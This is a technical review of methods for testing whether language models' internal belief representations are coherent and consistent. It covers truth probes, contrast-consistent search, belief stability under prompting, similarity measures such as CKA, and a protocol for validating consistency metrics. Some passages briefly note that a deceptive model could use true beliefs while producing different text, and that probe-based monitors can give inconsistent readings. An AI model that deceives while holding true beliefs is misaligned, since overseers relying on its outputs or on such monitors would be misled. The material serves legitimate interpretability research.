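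### Confidence can look like coherence

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, who tested models' answers rather than their internal states, warn that a system whose probabilities are near 0 or 1 has little room to violate the rule for negations. The same is true of probes. If each score contains random noise with standard deviation *S*, and the probe's typical credences are *p* for the claim and 1 − *p* for its negation, Hess and Levine calculate that the expected incoherence under KL divergence is roughly

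*S*²*p*(1 − *p*)/2

This is about five times lower at *p* = 0.95 than at *p* = 0.5. Under squared loss, the same derivation gives a value about 28 times lower. A confident probe can therefore look much more coherent than an equally noisy but less confident one.

One remedy is to also report the sum of the two raw scores, which should be zero and whose noise doesn't depend on *p*. Another is to compare two probes only on claims to which they give similar credences, as Li and colleagues did with two models. Li and colleagues also estimated how much incoherence would arise just from asking the same question twice. The equivalent baseline for a probe comes from refitting it on different halves of the training questions.

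A probe that assigns 50% to every claim passes every negation test, but it fails on three claims of which exactly one must be true, because its credences add up to 1.5 instead of 1. The nearest coherent set assigns a third to each claim, so the incoherence is 3 × 2 × (1/6)² ≈ 0.17. A good test set should include some such triples.

### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used coherence to train a probe instead of testing one. Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs pairs of claims and negations but no information about which are true. Hess and Levine give the loss for one pair as

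loss = (*q* + *q′* − 1)² + min(*q*, *q′*)²

where *q* is the credence in the claim and *q′* the credence in its negation. The first term is the incoherence under 2(*p* − *q*)². The second penalises indecision, such as returning 50% for everything. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, and 1 and 0 have none. But 0 and 1 have no loss either, since swapping *q* and *q′* changes nothing. The training can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood, so somebody has to decide afterwards which end is which.

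Hess and Levine propose extending the method to several layers, several wordings of each claim, and claims linked by "and" and "or". Finding that the probes' credences fit together would be some reason to say that the model has beliefs about the claims. If they didn't fit together, the model might have no such beliefs, or the probes might have missed them. Hess and Levine did not test this proposal on a language model.

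Once a probe has been trained to minimise incoherence, low incoherence on the training claims is no longer evidence that the represented beliefs fit together. Suppose the training set has 500 claims and their negations, and the layer has 4,096 dimensions. Because there are only 1,000 states, fewer than the number of dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any scores, even if the states are random numbers. We could toss a coin for each pair, give one member a score of 10 and the other −10, and get a loss of almost zero. A fair test needs claims that were not used in training. It should preferably also use other logical relations, such as "and" and "or" for a probe trained only on negations.

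Averaging the two credences invalidates the test in the same way. Replacing *q* by (*q* + 1 − *q′*)/2, and *q′* by one minus that, turns 0.7 and 0.5 into 0.6 and 0.4, which are coherent by construction. Averaging may well improve the probe's answers, but the incoherence has to be computed from the original credences.

### Why coherence is too weak

Testing a probe on new claims can reveal that it has fit random numbers, but not that it reads some other property that generalises. Many such properties could score perfectly on coherence and decisiveness. A possible world assigns each claim a one if it is true and a zero if it is false, and every coherent set of credences is a weighted average of possible worlds. Credences that match a single world are therefore perfectly coherent and perfectly decisive, even if that world is not the actual one. With 20 independent claims, 1,048,576 sets of credences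 get a perfect score, and only one of them is correct.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* objects that a probe found by contrast-consistent search might track what is true in some other world, such as a story in which space is full of air. It might also track what most Westerners believe, or what is both true and easy to verify. The last two aren't coherent for every claim, because people may have no opinion and some truths are hard to check, but they come close on the common facts that researchers usually test. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023. In experiments, the probes also proved fragile when sentences contained negations.

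The paper therefore sets four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the probe should mostly be right about questions on which the model can be expected to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the credences should roughly obey the laws of probability, survive rewording, and extend to combinations of claims. A probe that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and".
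- Uniformity: one way of reading the states should work across subjects, from cities to the sizes of numbers. A direction that reverses when the subject changes fails this standard.
- Use: the model should use the representation in producing its output.

Accuracy rules out the story world, but researchers can check it only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being accepted by scientists. One group's probes, trained on labelled statements without negations, were over 80% accurate on common facts. With negated statements added, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes received some training on other negated sentences. A coherence check would have revealed this failure without labels, because if a probe gives "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" the same credence, the two add up to one only when both are 50%.

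To test whether a model uses a represented belief, researchers can ask it whether a statement is true, push its internal state towards the false end of the direction that represents truth, and see whether the answer changes. The results are harder to interpret for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change a representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next verb should change from "are" to "is". But the effect of changing a belief depends on the model's goal, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both use true beliefs but produce different text.

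Meeting all four standards may not be enough to show that a direction represents truth. A direction that represents what educated people believe would be accurate on settled facts, nearly coherent, and usable across subjects. Using it would also help the model predict text, since educated people wrote much of its training text. Misconceptions common among educated people could help distinguish this direction from one that represents truth, provided there is independent evidence that the model has learned the correct answers.

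### Whether a language model ought to be coherent

Scoring credences for coherence seems to assume that a model ought to be coherent. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) presents an argument against this assumption, then replies to it. The argument is that a false belief is defective, while an imagined scene can be false without being defective. The states of a model trained only to predict text are defective if they lead to bad predictions, but a false state that improves predictions is not. On this view, such states aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world.

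The training text also contains contradictions. Suppose "yes" follows 60% of the questions about whether a claim is true and 55% of the questions about whether its negation is true. A perfect predictor would give "yes" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, which sum to more than 1, and making them coherent would make its predictions worse. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

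Hofweber and colleagues accept this argument for models that have only learned to predict ordinary text. They reply that further training can add truth as a standard, for instance when human raters reward truthful answers. A camera or training text selected for being true might do the same. Once truth is the aim, the laws of probability apply because, by Predd's theorem, for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth, whatever the truth is. They acknowledge that raters can reward only what the raters themselves believe to be true, which weakens the reply.

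Training a model both to reproduce text and to aim at the truth places conflicting demands on it. Incoherent credences may mean that the model is failing to aim at the truth or that it is accurately reproducing contradictory text. To tell which, researchers would have to train models on text with a known amount of contradiction. Hofweber and colleagues report that a companion study did this and found that the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent its training data was.

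*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* offers a different reply, arguing that a system's training goal doesn't determine how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. This is compatible with the view that the model's states should be judged only against the data, since a state can track the truth without being defective when it fails to.

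The dispute over whether a model's credences ought to be coherent matters less for measurement than for philosophy. If a probe assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation, a monitor that relies on it may give different results depending on which of the two someone enters, and this is a problem whichever side is right. The dispute does affect how the result should be described, because incoherence needn't be a fault in a model trained only to predict text.

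Hofweber and colleagues also define credences without using a probe. They ask the model whether a claim is true, add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, and divide by the total for yes and no. If "yes" and its equivalents have a probability of 45%, "no" and its equivalents 15%, and evasive replies the rest, the credence is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The definition doesn't require the credence in the negation to be 0.25, so the credences can be incoherent. This method is a natural baseline for a probe, although they say it wouldn't work for a model that can lie.

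### Changing which statements count as true

Beliefs that fit together should also remain stable when somebody adds an unrelated assumption. Being told that Norminsk is in Jamoates, two invented places, is no reason to doubt that Surat is in India. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this stability called P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth). The paper applies it to 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about city locations, uses of medicines and word meanings.

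Besides true and false statements, the data contain statements that are neither. Some are fictional, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and the models have probably met them in training. Others are synthetic, like the one about Norminsk, with names that the experimenters generated and checked against real ones. The test has a version for internal states and a version for answers:

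1. Fit a linear probe to separate true statements from everything else, and record which held-out true statements it accepts. For the answers, ask the model whether each of these statements is true, false or neither.
2. Relabel one group, such as the fictional statements, as true and refit the probe. For the answers, put 100 statements from the group in front of each question.
3. Compute the retraction rate, which is the share of previously accepted true statements that are no longer accepted.

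If 200 true statements pass at first and 50 of them fail afterwards, the retraction rate is 0.25. With prompting, the median rates across models were:

| Statements placed in the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with letter patterns from real statements | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic, with letter patterns from fictional statements | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Fictional | 0.27 | 0.34 |
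| Fictional, only those true in their own stories | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The differences were smaller for medicines. Refitting the probe had far less effect than prompting. Retraction rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for words, and the synthetic statements did not always have the larger effect.

To check that the synthetic statements were less familiar, Dies and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the key words in a statement. On average, it was highest for true statements, followed by false, fictional and synthetic ones. The group with the lowest probabilities, synthetic statements with fictional letter patterns, also caused the most retractions in both columns of the table. The retracted statements often involved rare or technical terms, or ambiguous names such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio. Dies and colleagues describe the link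 with familiarity as an association, since they could not observe the training data or rule out every other factor that varies with familiarity.

They also regard the two versions of the test as broadly in agreement, but the versions measure different things. Refitting the probe doesn't change the model, so the held-out true statements keep the same states and only the boundary between "true" and "not true" moves. A low retraction rate therefore means that a linear probe can move the fictional or synthetic statements to the true side without losing many real truths. Prompting does change the states. The number of statements may also affect the result. Prompting always used 100, while refitting for cities relabelled 700 fictional statements or 1,752 synthetic ones of the first kind.

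Retractions under prompting don't necessarily show lost beliefs either. The test counts "neither true nor false" as a retraction, so a model that treats the whole quiz as fictional after seeing a list of invented places will seem to have dropped its beliefs about real cities. After synthetic prompts, models were also often less likely to accept true statements they had initially rejected than they were after fictional prompts. This is consistent with nonsense making them less likely to call any statement true.

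A direct comparison would apply the original probe to the states the model computes after reading the 100 statements. If the probe still classified the true statements as true while the model's answers changed, the prompt would have affected mainly the model's output. If the probe's classifications changed along with the answers, as they did for Gemma in the conversation about chakras, the model's internal judgement may have changed too, or the probe may have been tracking the expected answer all along.

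## Validating a consistency metric

Researchers need to test a consistency score before treating it as evidence about a network. The score should change when they deliberately alter the network's consistency and stay the same when they alter something irrelevant. It should also predict behaviour that wasn't used to build it, and track states that the network uses. Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the others. For example, the length of a rewording might predict quite well whether a model changes its answer, without measuring the model's states.

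### Early tests

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, use the statistical terms sensitivity and specificity for the first two requirements. A measure is sensitive if it responds to changes that matter, and specific if it is unaffected by changes that don't.

One test of specificity used copies of BERT, a 12-layer language model, that differed only in their random seeds. A good metric should rate matching layers of two copies as more similar than distant layers of one copy. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the directions that account for more of a layer's activity, failed this test because it placed layer 7 of one copy further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did much better, and Procrustes distance fell between the two.

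One sensitivity test deleted principal components from a layer, smallest first, until the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different seeds. Before any deletion, a probe on the layer could tell whether a film review was positive with 80% accuracy (chance is 50%). PWCCA reached the threshold after about 55% of the components were deleted, when the probe's accuracy was 75%. Procrustes distance reached it after about 85% were deleted, when accuracy was 70%, and CKA after 97%, when accuracy was 63%. CKA is insensitive here because it weights each component by roughly the fourth power of its size. A component a tenth as large as the biggest one gets a ten-thousandth of the weight, compared with a hundredth in Procrustes distance.

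Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass/fail tests with a correlation. They took the representation with the highest accuracy as a reference, computed every other representation's distance from it and its difference in accuracy, and correlated the ranks:

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and training seed | Film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
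| Deleted components and training seed | Film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Training and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Training and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row undermines the specificity test. Accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60% across fine-tuning seeds, and all three measures detected part of this difference. A measure unaffected by the seed would have missed it. Anyone testing specificity should therefore first check that the supposedly irrelevant change does not affect behaviour.

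A year earlier, Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, had used a consistency score to predict behaviour. The behaviour was the generalisation gap, which is a network's accuracy on its training images minus its accuracy on new ones. Their score, the Davies-Bouldin index, compares the scatter within classes to the distance between them:

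index = (1/*κ*) Σᵢ max over *j* ≠ *i* of (*S*ᵢ + *S*ⱼ)/*M*ᵢⱼ

Here *κ* is the number of classes, *S*ᵢ is the scatter of the states for class *i*, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of classes *i* and *j*. A lower index means the states are more consistent. If two classes each have a scatter of 1 and their centres are 4 apart, the index is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

Their entry won a NeurIPS competition on predicting generalisation, but it multiplied the consistency index by the network's error rate on blends of two training images from the same class, so the win isn't strong support for consistency alone as a predictor. The index did much less well by itself. On a scale where 0 means that a measure carries no information about the generalisation gap, it got 1.76 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 7.98 for networks trained on house numbers. Sharpness, an older measure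 based on how a network's loss responds to small changes in its weights, got 1.77 and 15.85.

The index reached 25.22 and 22.19 when Natekar and Sharma chose a layer to suit these two tasks. But if that choice depended on the gaps the index is meant to predict, the result needs to be confirmed on other networks.

### The ReSi benchmark

ReSi, a benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of similarity measures described here. It tests 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). It is hard to know which representations really are similar, and ReSi uses two methods to determine this.

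Grounding by prediction assumes that networks with different outputs should have different states. Two of the six tests use it, on networks that differ only in their training seeds:

1. Accuracy difference: does lower similarity go with a larger gap in accuracy?
2. Output difference: does lower similarity go with larger differences between the networks' predictions for individual inputs?

Grounding by design creates the differences through training, or uses the known order of a network's layers:

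3. Label randomisation: can the measure separate networks trained on correct labels from those trained on partly or wholly random ones?
4. Shortcut features: can it separate networks by how reliably an artificial clue in their training data gave away the label?
5. Augmentation: can it separate networks by how much their training data had been altered, for instance by rewording?
6. Layer order: do similarities within one network fall as layers get further apart?

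Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Even within language its results vary widely. These are the scores for BERT fine-tuned on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews:

| Test | CKA | Best of the 24 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | 0.35 (difference in uniformity) |
| Output difference | 0.48 | 0.56 (rank similarity of neighbours) |
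| Label randomisation | 0.59 | 0.99 (mean cosine after alignment) |
| Shortcut features | 0.38 | 0.64 (three neighbourhood measures) |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.62 (distance correlation) |
| Layer order | 0.96 | 1.00 (PWCCA) |

The scores use two scales. The first two and the last are rank correlations, for which chance is 0. The other three are areas under a precision-recall curve, which reach 1 when every pair of networks from the same group is more similar than every pair from different groups. For these three, chance is the share of pairs that come from the same group. With four groups of five networks, that is 40 of 190 pairs, or 0.21, so CKA's 0.38 for shortcuts would be only slightly better than chance.

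No measure is best overall, because the tests check for different things. Accuracy is a crude grounding, since two networks can both get 90% of reviews right and make quite different mistakes. CKA does far better when the grounding is individual predictions. Taking the size of the states into account helps in some tests and hurts in others. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale each matrix to the same overall size. For label randomisation in BERT, the unscaled version scores 0.86 and the scaled one 0.49. For layer order, the scaled version scores higher, 0.99 to 0.89. Networks that memorised random labels apparently differ from the others partly in how large their states are, and scaling removes that difference.

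Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns, so two networks in the same group may work differently inside. They also use only the final hidden layer, except in the layer test.

A more basic problem is that ReSi compares different networks or layers, not one model's representations across rewordings or a conversation. Measures that ignore rotations can therefore do well on it, although a test within one model should detect rotations. CKA's first place for language is a good reason to use it to compare two fine-tuned models, but it gives no reason to use it to compare two wordings. The plain mean cosine, which suits comparing wordings, isn't among the 24 measures.

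*Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024) is closer to what such a person needs. It concerns networks that estimate a person's pulse from video. It uses CKA to compare one network's states for two datasets layer by layer, and predicts that the more similar the states are, the smaller the network's error on the second dataset should be. One weakness, which the paper mentions, is that the two datasets contain different videos. CKA needs matched rows, so part of any difference comes from the mismatch. Rewordings don't have this problem, because each one has its original.

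ReSi's two kinds of grounding also work for a single model. Grounding by design comes from changes deliberately made to the model's internal states, and grounding by prediction comes from changes in its answers.

### Moving CKA without changing the network

Some changes to the states have no effect on what a network does and still ruin its CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some of the states in a copy of X all move the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, CKA between X and the copy approaches

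ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of the unmoved states‖² / (mean squared length of all states) · √γ

where ρ is the share of states that stay put, γ is the participation ratio, and X has been centred. Suppose half the states move, the mean of the other half has a squared length equal to 10% of the average, and γ is 4. CKA then falls towards 1 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Moving a single state is enough if it goes far enough. With 10,000 states of equal length and γ = 100, CKA falls towards about 0.001, although 9,999 states are exactly where they were.

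One experiment used the states of an image network for 10,000 photographs. A linear classifier could sort these states into their classes with about 91% accuracy. When one class was moved further from the others, in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes, the CKA between the old and new states fell quickly to near 0. A single linear classifier could still sort both sets of states with over 90% accuracy.

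They also trained a network to change the CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% before this training, 85.5% after training to make all the layers similar, and 85.4% after training to make them all dissimilar. They made the table of scores form pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. They found that the network had raised its CKA by pushing part of one class away from everything else.

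Davari and colleagues say that many applications of CKA may never encounter these changes, and some, such as the carrot drawing, require deliberate training. But outliers also occur naturally, and they cite earlier work that traced a well-known pattern in the CKA of large networks to a few dominant inputs. They recommend using several measures together. A metric that has served as a training target also needs to be validated again afterwards, because training may have raised the score without improving the property it is meant to measure.

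The fall in CKA is a false alarm if CKA is used to test whether an old classifier still works, but it correctly reflects a change in the distances between inputs.

### What a high score guarantees

A low CKA can be a false alarm, but one might hope that a high one is at least good news. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show what it guarantees. Let *z* be a target, with one number for each input, such as 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If large weights carry a cost, the best weights for reading *z* from X are proportional to Xᵀ*z*, and the resulting readout is XXᵀ*z*. The readout from Y is YYᵀ*z*. The agreement between the two is their inner product:

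*z*ᵀXXᵀYYᵀ*z*

The average of this over random targets with uncorrelated entries is ‖YᵀX‖², the numerator of CKA. The denominator scales it so that perfect agreement gives 1. CKA is therefore the average agreement between readouts over all possible targets, most of which are of no interest to anyone.

Readouts can agree closely on average across targets and still disagree completely on one of them. In an earlier example, CKA stayed at 0.9999 when an unrelated pattern replaced a low-variance column. If the target is 1 for the third input, −1 for the fourth and 0 for the rest, the readout from the original matrix reproduces it perfectly, while the readout from the altered matrix is 0 for every input.

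Harvey and colleagues also give a formula for the agreement on the worst target. With centred states, this agreement is never above zero, because a target that is the same for every input can't be read from either matrix. It is more useful to report the agreement on targets that matter, such as truth labels, which they mention as an option for future work.

Procrustes distance gives a stronger guarantee, because when it is small, the average difference between readouts is also small. The reverse holds only if the difference between the two tables of inner products is concentrated in a few directions. For example, with both matrices scaled so that the largest possible Procrustes distance is 1.41, an average squared difference of 0.02 between readouts limits the distance to 0.45 if the participation ratio of the difference between the tables is 2, but only to 1 if the ratio is 50.

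*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that when CKA is close enough to 1, the Procrustes error after the best rescaling is small and a linear map can predict one set of states from the other. A good linear prediction does not imply a high CKA. These results don't guarantee that the low-variance column is preserved, because Procrustes error and linear prediction quality are both totals over all directions, and a column with 1% of the variance hardly affects them.

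Experiments agree with the theory. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusted synthetic data to raise its similarity score with each of five sets of brain recordings, and checked whether variables relevant to the subject's task could be decoded from it. A score near 1 did not guarantee that they could, particularly for CKA and for linear regression without held-out data. Measures also differed a lot in the score the synthetic data had to reach before it encoded the task variables as well as the recordings did. A rule such as "above 0.9 is consistent" has no basis unless someone has established it for that measure and that kind of data.

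### Planting known changes

The rest of this section describes a protocol for validating a metric of one model's consistency. The pass marks are suggestions, and their exact values matter less than whether researchers write them down before seeing any results.

Start with a set of yes/no questions, half of which have "Yes" as the correct answer. Record the "Yes" and "No" states for each question and make an exact copy of them. Then damage the copy in a known share of the questions, chosen at random, in one of three ways: apply a single random rotation to their states, reverse the sign of their states, or swap their states with those of other questions in the same share. Both states of a question get the same treatment. If all states are centred and of equal length, and the average margin starts at 4, the expected scores are:

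| Change | Measure | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Mean cosine | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| | Debiased CKA | 1 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1 |
| | Margin | 4 | 3.6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sign flip | Mean cosine | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| | Debiased CKA | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| | Margin | 4 | 3.2 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Swap | Mean cosine | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
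| | Debiased CKA | 1 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 |
| | Margin | 4 | 3.6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The CKA values follow from how each change affects the inner products between pairs of questions. With 10% of signs flipped, 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²) have both signs flipped or neither, so their inner product is unchanged. The other 18% have their inner product reversed, which gives 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. After a rotation, the inner products of those 18% become unrelated to their old values, so the score is 0.82. After a swap, only pairs in which neither question moved keep their inner product (0.9² = 0.81). The rotation row assumes that the states vary equally in every direction. If a few directions dominate, CKA is higher, up to 0.91, 0.79 and 0.71 for the three partial rotations.

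CKA falls when a rotation or sign flip affects only some of the questions but returns to 1 when it affects all of them, so it can't be the only measure for one network. A test that applied changes to at most half of the questions would not reveal this problem.

The same changes work on real rewordings, where the scores start lower and shrink in roughly the same proportions. If the mean cosine between originals and rewordings is 0.80, swapping 10% of the rewordings should bring it to 0.72. Swapped questions are easy to detect because they are usually about something else. A harder test replaces some of the rewordings with near misses, such as a question about light in place of one about sound. No formula gives the expected score for near misses, but it should fall steadily as more rewordings are replaced.

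A reasonable pass mark is that every score lands within 0.05 of its expected value or, for margins, within 5% of the starting value. In addition, damaging 10% of the questions must move the score outside the 95% interval for the undamaged set.

### Changes that should not matter

The second test alters something that the claim treats as irrelevant. Three controls cover the most common problems:

- Length: add a neutral phrase to half of the rewordings.
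- Format: turn half of the questions into commands, such as "State whether sound can travel through a vacuum."
- Vector norm: multiply some of the states by a constant, without changing their direction.

The first two controls change the input, so researchers should check that the model's answers stay the same. If the answers differ, the change was relevant. Varying the norm only rescales the states, but it can shift some metrics surprisingly far. Tripling the length of 10% of the centred states leaves the mean cosine at 1, but it raises the average margin from 4 to 4.8 and lowers debiased CKA from 1 to 0.80, about as much as rotating 10% of the states does. Natural differences in length are usually smaller, but a few outliers can have the same effect, as in the experiments by Davari and colleagues.

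The metric passes if an irrelevant change moves the score less than half as much as swapping 10% of the questions does.

The following example and its numbers are invented. A team wants to monitor whether a chatbot represents questions and their rewordings similarly. Its metric is the mean cosine similarity between the states of 400 questions and their rewordings, averaged over all tokens. The score starts at 0.80 and falls to 0.72, 0.61 and 0.40 with swaps in 10%, 25% and 50% of the questions. These scores are almost exactly as expected, so the metric passes the first test.

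The team then puts "Could you please help me with the following?" in front of every rewording. The chatbot's answers don't change, but the score falls by 0.10 to 0.70. The pass mark allowed a drop of less than 0.04, so the metric fails. Swapping 12.5% of the questions would lower the score by the same amount, so the team couldn't use it to distinguish polite users from a model that confuses one question in eight. The cause is probably the averaging, since the added words make up a large part of the average.

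The team switches to the state at the last token. Adding the polite phrase now lowers the score only from 0.78 to 0.77. That is encouraging, but the team chose the fix after seeing these questions, so it has to repeat both tests on new questions before it can say that the new metric passes.

### Predicting answer changes

A metric that passes the first two tests measures something about the states, but it may be unrelated to the model's behaviour. The third test is to use the metric to predict, for each question, whether the model will change its answer when given a new wording.

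1. Write at least four wordings of each question. Compute the question's consistency score from three of them and keep the fourth for testing.
2. Record whether the model's answer to the fourth wording differs from its answer to the original.
3. Fit a baseline that uses only outputs: the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No", and whether the answers to the first three wordings agreed.
4. Fit a second predictor that has the consistency score as well, and compare the two on questions that played no part in the fitting. Questions on the same topic should all go into the same half.

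Suppose the baseline has an AUROC of 0.78, and the consistency score on its own has 0.74. The score is far better than chance but may still add nothing to the baseline, because it might only reflect how close the model was to a tie between "Yes" and "No". The score is useful if combining it with the baseline raises the AUROC above 0.78. A possible threshold is an improvement of at least 0.02, with a 95% interval that excludes zero.

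The test needs enough changed answers to be informative. If a model changes its answer to 5% of questions when they are reworded, 500 questions give about 25 changes and 2,000 give about 100. Models change their answers to harder questions more often, so using harder questions helps.

The test can't catch answers that are consistently wrong, because they never change. Reporting results separately for correct and incorrect answers would at least show whether the metric behaves differently on the two.

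### Intervening on the measured component

A consistency score can predict a model's answers without measuring anything the model uses to produce them, because some of the information in the model's internal states is only correlated with whatever determines the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the component a metric measures by changing that component and checking the model's answer. They start with a rewording for which the metric shows an inconsistency and the model's answer differs from its answer to the original question. They then replace the measured component of the rewording's state with the same component from the original's state, leave the rest unchanged, and run the remaining layers. For a truth probe, the component is the state's position along the probe's direction. If the model uses this component, its answer should move back towards its answer to the original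 question.

Two controls are necessary. The first moves the state by the same distance as the swap, but in a random direction. The component swaps between rewordings described earlier lacked this control. The second takes the component from an unrelated question with the same answer as the original. If that works equally well, the component carries the answer, "Yes" or "No", and not the content of the question, which is acceptable for a truth probe but not for a metric of meaning. Taking components from real questions also keeps the states within their normal range, which matters because moving a state very far in any direction can disrupt the output.

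Steering in the same direction can have opposite effects at different turns, so a metric for conversations needs this test at both early and late turns. A reasonable pass mark is that the intervention moves the log odds of the answer in the predicted direction at every turn tested, and at least twice as far as the random control does. A metric that passes the prediction test and fails this one may still be a useful warning sign, but it shouldn't be described as measuring what the model relies on.

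### Repeating the tests

The last step is to repeat the tests with other inputs, layers, models and seeds. The number of inputs needed depends on the measure. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models on 500 random subsets of 10,000 images and found that linear CKA barely changed between subsets. A version of CKA that responds only to very close neighbours needed 30,000 images. A metric meant to separate a question from its near misses also depends on close neighbours, so it probably needs more questions than one that separates topics.

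The safest way to choose a layer is to select it using half of the questions, apply the pass marks to the other half, and report the results for every other layer alongside it. In Natekar and Sharma's test, changing the layer changed the same index from 1.76 to 25.22. If the claim is about language models in general, the metric should pass in several model families and at several sizes. If it passes in only one model, the claim should name that model.

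Seeds are the hardest to vary because most large language models have been trained only once. ReSi could draw on 25 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained from different seeds, but with a single trained model, researchers can only refit the probe, resample the questions and repeat any fine-tuning. Results from Ding and colleagues suggest that this may be too easy a test. With one trained BERT and 100 fine-tuning seeds, their measures had correlations of about 0.5 with accuracy on misleading sentences. When the original training seed varied too, no correlation was above 0.25. The second experiment also used a smaller BERT and different test sentences, so varying the training seed may not account for the whole drop.
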